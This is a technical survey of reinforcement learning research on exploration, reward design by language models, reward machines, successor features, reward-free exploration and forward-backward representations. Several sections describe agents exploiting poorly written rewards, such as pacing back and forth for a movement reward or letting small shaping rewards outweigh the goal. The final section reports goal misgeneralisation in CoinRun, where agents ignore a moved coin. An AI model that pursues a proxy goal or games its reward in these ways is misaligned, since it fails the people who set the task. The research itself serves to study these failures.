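| PPO with a transformer | 2 billion | 41.9 |
| The same agent with a hand-written curriculum | 2 billion | 46.7 |
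| PPO with an LSTM (Cornelisse) | 20 billion | 162 |

The curriculum let the agent start practice episodes with equipment and on floors it had already reached, and made some of these episodes easier. With the same number of steps, it raised the share of episodes in which the agent defeated a gnome warrior from zero to 20 percent. But it added less than 5 points to the return, and Cornelisse's agent, which did not use the curriculum, scored more than 100 points higher.

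The number of steps probably isn't the whole explanation. In 2024, Matthews and colleagues ran PPO with memory for 10 billion steps. It scored barely higher than after 1 billion and still did not get into the Gnomish Mines. Doubling that run would probably not have taken the agent from the dungeon to the fire realm, five floors further down.

Cornelisse attributes the game's difficulty to long-term planning and to working out which earlier actions led to a reward. Both are separate from the problem of finding rewards. In *Training artificial electric fish in under a minute* (2026), she lists what she thinks is needed to train policies in simulation: a clear objective, a sufficiently accurate simulator, and many samples with fast iteration. This is her general view, based largely on work with simulated driving, not a measurement of which factors mattered in Craftax.

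An agent may also plateau because of how it is trained. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO* studied Kinetix, another open-ended environment, where an earlier PPO agent had stopped improving after 5 billion steps. PPO kept improving long after that point when it was trained on many more parallel copies of the environment, with the other settings adjusted to match. If the same holds in Craftax, the 2024 plateau is weak evidence that PPO needed a better exploration method.

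### When more steps are not enough

More training steps can replace an exploration method as long as the next reward is only moderately rare. Episodes last up to 10,000 steps, so 20 billion steps contain at least 2 million episodes. An achievement that the current policy reaches once in 100,000 episodes would then occur about 20 times. Each achievement the agent learns can make others easier to reach.

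This approach depends on a fast simulator. At the top speed that Matthews and colleagues measured for Craftax, 20 billion steps take about 21 hours. At the 133 steps per second they measured for MineRL, the same number would take almost five years. When a simulator is slow, a method that learns from fewer steps can help a great deal. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that used a learned model of the game to reach 69.7 percent of the maximum reward on Craftax-Classic after a million steps. DreamerV3 reached 53.2 percent, and human players 65.0 percent. PPO can reach about 90 percent, but Matthews and colleagues trained it for a billion steps.

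An agent needs a suitable reward as well as experience. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) trained an agent on Craftax-Classic to reach separate goals on request. After a billion steps, it succeeded 91 percent of the time when asked for a stone pickaxe but never when asked for an iron one. The 2024 PPO agent with memory, which was rewarded for every achievement along the way, made iron pickaxes reliably after the same number of steps. The two agents used different learning algorithms, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

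The last achievements in Craftax-Classic are the clearest evidence against relying on scale. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained PPO on this simpler game for 100 billion steps, five times as many as Cornelisse used. The agent completed almost every achievement in each episode but struggled to eat a plant or collect a diamond. A copy saved after 10 billion steps collected a diamond in 35 percent of 10,000 test episodes.

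At that rate, another 10 billion steps would include more than 3 million episodes with a diamond, so the agent had many successes to learn from. Every map contains at least one diamond, but *SCALAR* argues that the map is so large that agents usually die before they find one. In every episode, the agent has to search an unfamiliar map efficiently while staying alive. PPO did not teach it this skill in 100 billion steps, and a novelty bonus that fades over training would not necessarily do so either.

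## Reward functions written by language models

Dreamer's milestones came from people who knew Minecraft. A large language model trained on a great deal of text about the game can also write such a list, along with code that checks when the agent has obtained each item. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed et al., 2025) tested this in Craftium, an open-source platform that resembles Minecraft and generates a new world for each episode.

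The task was to mine a diamond after gathering wood, stone and iron. The researchers trained two kinds of PPO agent for 10 million steps each. One kind received a reward only for the diamond, while the other also received rewards from a reward machine written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

### A reward machine for the diamond task

A reward machine is a small finite-state automaton that tracks which sub-tasks the agent has completed. After each step, a labelling function checks the game for events such as obtaining wood. Some events move the machine to a new state, and each such transition can give the agent a reward in addition to the game's own.

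The machine for Craftium has five states:

| State | Collected so far | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Nothing | Get wood | u₁ | 0.25 |
| u₁ | Wood | Get stone | u₂ | 0.50 |
| u₂ | Wood and stone | Get iron | u₃ | 0.75 |
| u₃ | Wood, stone and iron | Get diamond | u₄ | 1.25 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and earns nothing. (The paper's own listing attaches all four rewards to the move from u₀ to u₁, which contradicts its transitions and would in effect reward only wood. The table assumes that each reward belongs to its own transition.)

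A second piece of wood earns nothing, so this is a milestone reward with a fixed order. The agent also receives a numerical encoding of a sentence describing the current sub-task, so it doesn't have to remember which rewards are still available. Hafner and colleagues had solved the same problem by showing Dreamer its largest inventory so far.

The agents with the machine consistently learned the whole sequence, while those without it made negligible progress. Creus Castanyer and colleagues show this in learning curves averaged over three runs, but they do not state in the text how often the trained agents found a diamond.

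Three runs are enough to show a difference this large, but the experiment cannot show what caused it because the machine changed both the agent's reward and its input. In a separate test on grid-world tasks, an agent learning ten tasks at once needed both changes to maintain high performance. The Craftium experiment also did not compare the language model's list with one written by a person. Its new finding is that a language model could write a useful list for this game without correction.

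### What the machine leaves to chance

To produce a machine, one model writes a draft and a second criticises it over several rounds. A person can take the critic's place. Nobody had to do so for Craftium, which Creus Castanyer and colleagues attribute to the model's existing knowledge of games like Minecraft. Other environments did need human help:

- In a task with a locked door, the first machine ignored the possibility that the agent might drop the key.
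- In KeyCorridor, where the agent searches several rooms for a key, the first machine gave too few rewards. A person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms.
- In tasks with a simulated robot arm, the agent learned to grasp the object without moving it to the target. A person changed the sizes of the rewards.

The KeyCorridor problem would arise wherever the next sub-task is too hard for the agent to complete by chance. The Craftium agent, for example, still had to find its first wood with no reward to guide it.

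Creus Castanyer and colleagues also argue that the extra rewards preserve the original task's best policy under two conditions. No loop through the machine's states may have a positive total reward, and the reward for finishing must exceed everything the agent can collect without finishing. The Craftium machine has no loops, so it meets the first condition. But its first three rewards total 1.5, more than the 1.25 for the diamond, so the second condition also depends on the game's own reward for the diamond.

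The argument leaves out chance. When outcomes are uncertain, these rewards can favour a cautious policy, as Dreamer's milestones can. Suppose the game adds 1 for the diamond, which satisfies both conditions. A policy that always gets iron but never a diamond earns 1.5 per episode. One that gets a diamond in 30 percent of episodes and dies without earning any reward in the rest averages 0.3 × 3.75, or about 1.1. Potential-based shaping would not have this effect.

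### Eureka and the search for better reward code

Two years earlier, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had a language model write reward functions for simulated robots and improve them by trial and error. They gave GPT-4 a description of each task and the simulator code that defines its states and actions. Eureka then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. A PPO agent trains on each one that runs without errors.
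3. A separate fitness function, such as the success rate, scores the trained agents.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a report on its training, which it uses to write the next 16.

The report shows how each component of the reward changed during training. For example, if a penalty for spinning too fast never changes, GPT-4 can infer that the agent is not responding to it. When the report contained only the fitness scores, the average result on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

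Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten types of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on 24 of the tasks (83 percent). The comparison used the benchmarks' own learning settings, which favoured the human-written rewards because they suited them. But Eureka also had an advantage, since it could try 400 reward functions per task over five runs of five rounds each.

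Eureka needs a fitness function that distinguishes better agents from worse ones. If all 16 agents fail completely, their success rates are all zero, so the search can't use them to rank the agents, just as an agent can't use returns to rank its actions when every episode returns zero. The reports on individual reward components can still help GPT-4 revise the reward function.

A well-written reward also did not remove the need for a curriculum. Ma and colleagues tried to train a simulated hand to spin a pen between its fingers. An agent trained from scratch on Eureka's reward could not complete a single cycle. The agent succeeded only after it learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then continued training on the spinning task.

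### A separate critic for Minecraft

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to Minecraft, using GPT-4 in three roles. A designer writes the reward function. A critic checks the code for errors and can send it back up to three times. After the agent trains, an analyser examines the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts and suggests changes for the next version.

The designer chooses only the signs of the rewards. If *sparse* stands for final success or a serious failure such as death, and *dense* for progress along the way, the reward is

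R = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 sgn(dense)

One step of progress is therefore worth a tenth of success, whatever numbers GPT-4 writes.

These agents did not start from scratch. They had first learned to imitate about 153 hours of play by another program. Li and colleagues then compared several rewards for further training. MineCLIP, one of the alternatives, rewards the agent when the screen matches a written description of the goal. The table shows success rates on three tasks:

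| Further training | Find diamond ore | Reach a tree | Reach a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Reward only for success | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| Curiosity bonus | 39.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| MineCLIP reward | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| Generated reward | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

Comparing the generated reward with the sparse reward on the diamond task is misleading, because training on the sparse reward ruined a policy that had already worked fairly well. The agent often kept looking up, so it could not break the blocks in its way. The generated reward improved on the initial policy by only 6.3 percentage points. The improvement on trees is much stronger evidence, because the initial policy almost never reached one.

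Errors in generated code can misdirect an agent, as happened with the diamond reward. An early version rewarded movement, and the agent moved back and forth. The designer changed the code to reward new locations. A later version penalised the agent whenever lava was in view, so it looked up or down until the lava was off the screen, which stopped it from exploring. The designer then restricted the camera angle, and the agent learned to turn left or right and continue searching.

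With the designer alone, the success rate was 35.1 percent, lower than before the extra training. Adding the critic raised it to 40.5 percent, and adding the analyser instead raised it to 43.1 percent. The critic could catch, for example, code that used "magma" instead of the game's name for the block, "lava", a mistake that would keep a penalty from taking effect.

### First drafts and revisions in 2026

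Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied errors in rewards written by language models, using a collection of small grid worlds called MiniGrid. They had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for PPO agents, with ten runs per condition. In the DoorKey task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On an 8-by-8 grid, PPO succeeded in 2.3 percent of episodes with the task's own reward and in 97.6 percent with a generated reward that Claude had revised after short training runs.

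First drafts were less reliable. On a 5-by-5 version of DoorKey, PPO succeeded 99.8 percent of the time without a model-written reward and 85.3 percent of the time with a first draft. In a task that required avoiding lava, the first draft lowered the success rate from 64.4 to 38.2 percent, and revising it raised the rate only to 54.4 percent.

Wang and colleagues identify two common faults. In one, the model misunderstands the game's interface, as in the magma example. They call the other reward flooding, where small rewards accumulate until they outweigh the reward for completing the task. Suppose the code gives 0.02 for every step the agent carries the key. After 100 steps this adds up to 2, twice the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent then has a reason to hold the key and stay away from the goal, much as the first bicycle agent had a reason to keep circling.

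On the larger DoorKey grid, almost all the variation in results came from differences between the reward functions the language model wrote. Repeated training on the same function gave nearly identical results, so an agent's failure there mostly reflects its reward function rather than PPO.

It is less clear whether feedback from training caused the improvement, because the revised rewards also benefited from a prompt that described common faults. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison in which the language models received the same advice before writing their first drafts. It covered two tasks and three models, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the six differences between first drafts and revisions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Writing several candidates and choosing among them was also competitive with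 revision.

Other papers have changed how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises it as a tree, so the language model can return to earlier reward functions instead of always revising the latest winner, and reports better results than previous methods. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides the task into short sub-tasks before writing rewards, because code for a whole task tends to become complicated. Reward machines divide tasks in a similar way.

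### Structural sparsity

A list of sub-tasks may give an agent frequent rewards without teaching it what it needs to remember. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses reward machines to define this problem.

Let oₜ be the agent's observation at step t, aₜ its action, rₜ its reward and xₜ the state of a reward machine. The machine is perfect if its state and the current observation predict what happens next as well as the full history does:

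Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

A reward is structurally sparse if some machine gives every policy the correct expected return but is not perfect. Calculating the reward then takes less information than the agent may need to earn it. A reward is also structurally sparse if no machine can reproduce the correct expected returns.

In MysteryPath, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path, and any step off the path sends it back to the start. The path stays the same for the whole episode, so the agent can learn it by trial and error. The agent has to remember the path, but a machine with a single state can reproduce the reward because it only has to give 1 at the goal.

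Malegaonkar and colleagues trained PPO agents with five types of memory, and one without memory, in three environments. They also tested two episodic bonuses, including E3B from the Craftax experiments. In the second environment, the agent has to look at an object and later choose the matching side of a junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. In the third, it sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse. The table shows average success rates over ten runs, before and after adding E3B:

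| Type of memory | Invisible path | Object and junction | Ten symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% → 18% | 50% → 92% | 90% → 90% |
| RetNet | 16% → 56% | 49% → 91% | 0% → 0% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 76% → 97% | 33% → 31% |
| None | 6% → 0% | 35% → 50% | 0% → 0% |

On the invisible path, the bonus made agents explore, but only some types of memory could make good use of what they found. At the junction, the agent had to remember just one fact, and even the older GRU could do that once the bonus had encouraged the agent to explore. The bonus made little difference with the symbols because they appear on a fixed schedule, so there is nothing to search for.

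The researchers then changed the reward on the invisible path. These are the results for RetNet:

| Reward | Without bonus | With E3B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 16% | 56% |
| Goal and progress along the path | 75% | 61% |
| Goal and returning to known squares | 7% | 55% |
| Goal, with a penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 55% |

The second and third rewards are equally dense, but the agent learns the path only from the second. With the second reward, it does better without the bonus. The penalty doesn't change the best policy, since an agent that has learned the path can avoid the penalty. But an untrained agent can find the path only by making mistakes, and with the penalty it learned to stay on squares it had already found to be safe.

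These results suggest that a language model could write a dense reward for plausible sub-tasks and still make learning harder. They come from small environments and one learning algorithm. The formal theory explains only why the bonus had no effect on the symbols task, and the explanation for the other two patterns is based on the experiments.

### Writing the policy instead of the reward

A language model that can read the simulator's code may not need to write a reward at all. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave environment code to Codex, an OpenAI coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra. Codex wrote a program to choose the actions, then tested it in the environment and revised it. The finished program ran without the language model and received the same observations as the reinforcement learning agents.

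The programs did better than standard reinforcement learning methods without a world model on 15 of 16 tasks. DoorKey on the 8-by-8 grid allows a rough comparison with generated rewards. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Zhang and colleagues:

| Method | Source of guidance | Experience | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Goal reward | 3,000 episodes | 2.3% |
| PPO | Revised generated reward | Up to 4,500 episodes | 97.6% |
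| DQN | Goal reward | 10 million steps | 0% |
| DreamerV3 | Goal reward | 400,000 steps | At least 80% |
| Program by Codex | Source code and test episodes | 1,789 steps | At least 80% |

DreamerV3 learned the task from the goal reward alone, so a failure by PPO or DQN does not prove that an agent needs generated sub-goals. Codex needed far less experience because it did not have to discover by chance that a key opens a door.

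Zhang and colleagues also removed all intermediate rewards from several tasks and from the code that Codex could read. On four StarCraft battle maps, the reinforcement learning agents then never won. Codex's programs won every test battle on three of the maps, but on the fourth their win rate fell from 85 to 56 percent.

Access to the source code explains only part of this success. When Codex had only a task description and public documentation, it scored lower on eight of the 16 tasks, higher on three and the same on five. It still solved all four MiniGrid tasks every time. Much of its advantage must therefore have come from GPT-6 Astra's earlier training and from feedback on its test runs. The step counts include neither that training nor the computation used to run Codex.

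The advantage was smaller where success depended on precise movement. For a simulated two-legged walker, Codex reached the target score in about 530,000 steps and PPO in about 633,000. DreamerV3 achieved higher final scores on both versions of the walking task.

The programs could also depend on details of the environment they were written for. One that always avoided moving obstacles on an 8-by-8 grid succeeded 84 percent of the time on a 16-by-16 grid, but only 15 percent on a 6-by-6 grid with random starting positions. Codex then read the code for the new grids and revised the program once, without any test runs, and the revised program succeeded every time on both. A program revised the same way for a much larger StarCraft battle never won.

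## Collecting objects whose values change

A designer who changes the reward after training usually has to train the agent again, even if nothing else in the environment has changed. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed a way to avoid this when the new task involves the same things as earlier ones but those things have different values. For example, a factory's production line may stay the same while the prices of its goods change.

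The main test takes place in four connected rooms. The agent starts in one room, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal in the farthest one, which gives a reward of 1. The rooms also contain 12 objects of three kinds, which the agent picks up by passing over them. Each kind has a value between −1 and 1, so some are worth a detour and others are worth avoiding. Every 20,000 steps, the program draws new values at random and a new task begins. The rooms and the objects' positions never change.

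### Separating events from their values

The reward is featurised, so it splits into a list of features φ and a list of weights w:

r = φ·w

The first three entries of φ record which kind of object the agent has just picked up, and the fourth records whether it has reached the goal. The weights w are the values of these events. If the agent picks up an object of the second kind, φ is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the reward is the second weight. A new task changes w but not φ.

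The successor features of a policy, written ψ(s, a), are the expected discounted sum of future φ when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. If φ(t) is the feature list t steps later, then

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(0) + γφ(1) + γ²φ(2) + …]

Each entry of ψ predicts how many objects of one kind the policy will pick up, with later ones counting for less. Because w is the same at every step, it can move outside the sum:

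Q(s, a) = E[φ(0)·w + γφ(1)·w + …] = ψ(s, a)·w

An agent that knows a policy's ψ can therefore calculate how well the policy would do on a new task without trying it. (Contrastive reinforcement learning uses the same two letters for its networks, with a different meaning.)

The agent learns ψ with almost the same rule as Q-learning, using φ in place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + η[φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)]

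Here a′ is the action the policy would take in the new state. The agent can learn the weights by comparing each reward with its prediction, φ·w, and using the difference to correct w. With a learning rate of 1, the agent needs to pick up only one object of a kind to learn that kind's value.

### Apples, bolts and a new task

Generalised policy improvement uses these calculations to combine several stored policies. In each state, the agent rates every action by the best result that any stored policy would achieve after it:

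π(s) = the action a with the highest value of maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w

In a simple example, the agent starts on square 0 of a short corridor and can move left or right. An episode lasts three moves, and γ = 0.9.

| Square | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Apple | – | – | Start | Bolt | Apple |

The agent has two stored policies. The apple policy, which was trained with weights of 1 for apples and 0 for bolts, goes right because the apple on that side is two moves away and worth 0.9, while the other is three moves away and worth 0.81. It crosses the bolt on the way, which made no difference to its reward during training. The bolt policy, which was trained with the opposite weights, also goes right, but turns back after picking up the bolt.

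The new task gives 1 for an apple and charges 1 for a bolt, so w = (1, −1). The agent rates its first move as follows:

| First move | Policy afterwards | ψ for apples | ψ for bolts | Value on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Apple | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Left | Bolt | 0 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Right | Apple | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Right | Bolt | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The highest value is 0.81, so the agent goes left. It repeats the comparison on each square, keeps going left and gets the apple without touching the bolt. Neither the apple policy nor the bolt policy had learned to avoid anything, and on their own they would have returned −0.1 and −1 respectively.

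The same four rows cover every other pair of values. For example, if an apple is worth 1, going right is better when the penalty for a bolt is less than 0.09.

### What the method guarantees

Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy from any state. If the agent takes the top-rated action once and then follows the policy whose values gave that rating, it does at least as well as the best stored policy. Choosing again at each later step cannot make the result worse. If the stored values contain errors of up to ε, the combined policy can fall short of the best stored policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

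A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. If w is the new task's list of weights and wⱼ is that of the most similar task the agent has already solved, the loss is at most

2(φₘₐₓ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)/(1 − γ)

where φₘₐₓ is the greatest length of the feature list. The bound is loose. In the four rooms, γ is 0.95 and φₘₐₓ is 1, so weights that differ by a distance of only 0.1 allow a loss of 4, while no episode can return more than 13. The theorem is more useful for what it implies about a collection of policies: the loss shrinks as the collection comes to include tasks closer to the new one.

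Both results apply to tasks whose rewards are exact weighted sums of the features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to other tasks. It also shows that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as features, so the designer does not have to write φ by hand.

### Results in the four rooms

Barreto and colleagues compared three agents on 250 tasks in a row, a total of 5 million steps, and repeated the experiment 30 times. The first agent used Q-learning and started from scratch on each task. The second used probabilistic policy reuse, which picks a policy for each episode, favouring those that have scored well, and mixes an old policy's actions with those of the policy it is learning. The third used successor features and generalised policy improvement.

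Policy reuse roughly doubled the average return of Q-learning, and successor features more than doubled the return of policy reuse. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap between successor features and policy reuse, because Barreto and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for policy reuse and only nine for successor features, their own method.

The successor-feature agent had an advantage because its designers had given it the exact φ. Barreto and colleagues therefore also tested agents that learned their own features from the data Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks. These agents earned nothing during those tasks but then reached a good level faster than the agent with the exact features. The likely reason, as with dense rewards, is that the learned features were active almost everywhere, while the exact ones were nonzero only at a pick-up or at the goal.

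When the researchers switched off generalised policy improvement, so that the agent used only its newest ψ, it still did better than policy reuse at first, but the two eventually reached the same level. Choosing among many stored policies therefore accounts for most of the lasting advantage. Adding random noise to φ, or 15 worthless objects of six further kinds, reduced the return gradually but did not make the method fail.

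A second experiment used a simulated two-jointed arm with 12 target positions. The agent used neural networks and trained on four of the targets for 200,000 steps each. Its features were based on the distances to all 12 targets, and each step trained the successor features of all four policies, much as hindsight relabelling reuses a step for several goals. Training on one target also improved the agent's performance on the others, including the eight it never trained on.

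### Coffee and food

In December 2020, Barreto, Hou and colleagues published a follow-up, *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It presents the method as a way to divide a complex problem into smaller tasks. Their summary of the work, *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (2020), describes an experiment similar to the example of apples and bolts.

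The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid with ten objects, each either coffee or food. Whenever it picks one up, another appears in a random place. The agent first learned one policy for collecting coffee and one for collecting food. The researchers then gave it a task that rewarded coffee and penalised food, and compared the agent with Q-learning over 100 runs.

The combined policy performed well immediately. Q-learning started far below it and needed a lot of training to catch up, but eventually did better. The pattern was similar when the researchers varied the two values. The same two policies did reasonably well across many tasks, while Q-learning scored higher but had to learn each task separately. The combined policy is therefore a good starting point for further learning, but not necessarily the best policy. In a larger test, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk in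 three directions could walk in any direction.

### An object that neither policy has touched

Suppose a pearl lay on square 3 of the corridor throughout training, one square beyond the right-hand apple, and no episode ever reached it. The designer now adds a third entry to φ for pearls and sets a task with w = (1, −1, 10). The best plan is to go right three times, which returns −1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 8.0.

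The agent still goes left and earns 0.81. Its pearl entries in ψ started at zero and have stayed there because it has never picked up a pearl. Raising the pearl's value from 10 to 1,000 makes no difference, because 1,000 times zero is zero. If a neural network calculates ψ, the pearl entries are arbitrary in places the agent has never visited, and a large weight magnifies their errors.

The reward has the right form, and the guarantee still holds, since the agent does no worse than two policies that both ignore pearls. But the agent lacks experience with pearls. In the four rooms, random values ensured that the agent got experience with every kind of object. Each kind had a positive value in about 125 of the 250 tasks, which gave the agent a reason to collect it. The arm did not have to reach a target to learn about it, because every movement changed the distances to all 12 targets.

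More experience would solve only part of the problem. Even if the agent tried every action on every square and learned both policies' successor features perfectly, it would still go left, because neither policy goes on to the pearl and the correct pearl entry for each first move is therefore still zero. It would rate a step towards the pearl correctly only on square 2, with one move remaining.

Barreto and colleagues give a similar example in their 2020 summary. A commuter would do best to visit one café for food and then another for coffee, but generalised policy improvement finds this route only if a stored policy connects the two cafés. To collect the pearl, the agent needs both data from square 3 and a policy that leads there.

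### Exploring before any reward is given

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, propose gathering the data first. In an exploration phase, the agent moves through the environment without a reward and records what its actions do. In a planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to calculate a good policy from its records alone. Their algorithm has four steps:

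1. For each state and each time step, invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. Use an existing learning algorithm to find policies that collect it.
2. Play many episodes, each with a randomly chosen policy from this collection.
3. Use the records to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state.
4. For any reward function, calculate a near-optimal policy for the estimated environment.

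In the corridor, one of the invented rewards is for reaching square 3, so some of the policies lead there. When the pearl later gains a value, the fourth step finds the three moves to the right, even if no stored policy is good at the new task.

An agent cannot collect much data about states that are almost impossible to reach. Jin and colleagues show that the agent can safely ignore these states because they contribute almost nothing to any policy's return. With S states, episodes of H steps and a permitted loss of ε, the agent can ignore any state that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²). For 100 states, ten steps and a permitted loss of 0.1, this threshold is 5 in a million.

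The guarantee covers any number of reward functions, even if an adversary chooses them after the exploration phase. With A actions, the required number of episodes grows in proportion to

S²A/ε²

multiplied by a power of the episode length and some smaller factors. Learning a single known reward takes a number proportional to SA/ε², again leaving out the episode length. Preparing for every reward therefore costs about S times as much as learning one.

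Jin and colleagues prove that this extra factor is unavoidable in general. In some environments, each action in a state can lead to one of many others with nearly equal probabilities. The agent only has to estimate the average reward that follows each action if it is maximising a known reward, but it has to estimate the probability of every destination to be ready for any reward. It has to do this for each such state, and an environment can contain many of them.

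Later work found more efficient methods and cases that require less exploration. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the original algorithm is inefficient for long episodes because it learns to reach one state at a time. One later algorithm improves on it with a count-based bonus that shrinks as 1/n after n visits, instead of the usual 1/√n. If the agent must prepare for only N reward functions, the logarithm of N can replace the extra factor of S. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that the penalty disappears in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

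The original guarantee applies to tabular learning, and the table grows quickly as objects are added. Each of the 12 objects in the four rooms can be present or absent, which gives 4,096 combinations. With only 100 positions for the agent, there are 409,600 states, and S² is about 170 billion. Larger problems need a method that generalises from the states the agent has visited to similar ones.

### Forward-backward representations

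Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, replace the designer's features with learned ones. They start from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy. If r(s′) is the reward for visiting s′, the action value is

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

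where the sum runs over all states s′. This is the same calculation as ψ·w with a separate feature for every state.

A large environment has too many states for such a list, so the method trains two networks whose product approximates it:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′)

The backward network B turns each state into a short list of numbers, which plays the part of φ. The forward network F predicts the policy's future in the same terms, as ψ does. The list z identifies one policy from a whole family. For a new reward, the agent calculates

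z = Σ r(s′)B(s′)

and then always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. If the two networks reproduced the successor measure exactly, this policy would be optimal for any reward.

Suppose the corridor gives rewards for visiting squares, and B represents each of the seven squares by a list with a 1 in that square's place and 0s elsewhere. Then z is the list of each square's reward. If square 3 has a reward of 10, the policy matching the resulting z goes to square 3, so the agent isn't limited to recombining an apple policy and a bolt policy. Usually B's lists are much shorter than the number of states, and the networks have to represent similar states in similar ways.

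In practice, the agent cannot add up B over all states either, so it estimates z by averaging r(s′)B(s′) over the states in its memory. If the new task rewards only the pearl, and no stored state contains it, every term in the average is zero. Then z and the estimated value of every action are also zero, and the agent is no better off than if it had learned nothing. A designer who knows where the pearl is can calculate B for that square directly, but both networks would have to extrapolate to a place absent from their training data.

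### New rewards without further training

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent receives a new reward and has to perform well without further training. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that forward-backward representations have done better at this than methods based on successor features across a wider range of settings. The survey also lists as a challenge that zero-shot methods assume good exploration before the reward arrives.

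*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) uses the representation to decide where to explore. The agent trains several forward networks on the same data. The networks give similar values in familiar situations and tend to differ elsewhere. Every 100 steps, the agent draws many candidates for z and follows the policy whose estimated value varies most across the networks.

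The tests covered 15 tasks with four simulated walking or running bodies and a point moving through a maze. The agents explored without rewards. After every 100,000 steps, the researchers gave them the test rewards and measured their scores, using ten runs per method. They compared three ways of exploring:

- **Random actions** led to poor scores in all five environments.
- **Random choices of z**, as in the original method, worked much better. A random z selects a policy that behaves consistently for a while, like the bicycle riders with randomly chosen weights.
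- **Choosing z by disagreement** needed less data than random choices in every environment and ended with similar or better scores.

All the agents learned a forward-backward representation, so these differences are good evidence that how an agent collects data affects what it can do with a later reward. The size of the effect depends on the environment. With the simulated cheetah, one of the easier bodies, using disagreement to choose z improved little on choosing it at random. In the maze, where the agent always started in the same room and was tested on 20 different goals, the agent did noticeably worse if it kept one z for a whole episode.

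Disagreement can guide the agent only while it is still collecting data, because once the data is fixed, no new experience can correct the networks.

Tirinzoni and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reserve a share of the choices of z for reaching particular states. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names two limits on the quality of a forward-backward representation: the length of the lists and the coverage of the training data. It proposes a new rule for choosing z during exploration, aiming to train policies in simulation that can take on new rewards on a real robot.

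## CoinRun and mazes with keys and chests

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

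The reward for touching the coin had not changed, and the agents still handled the obstacles well. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, a term they took from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues. It occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. In a failure of capability, by contrast, the agent dies, gets stuck or acts at random.

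### Moving the coin

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that generate their own levels. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, too many for an agent to succeed by memorising moves. The agents saw only the screen image. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the episode.

The researchers then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. When they did this in 2 percent of the levels, or about 2,000, the agents missed the coin far less often in the tests, and larger shares helped further. Such a small share may have an effect partly because an agent that runs past the coin can stay in the level until the 1,000-step limit, so these levels would supply more than 2 percent of its experience.

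In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, spreading the coins evenly over only the last 20 percent of the level. The agent then found coins anywhere in the test levels.

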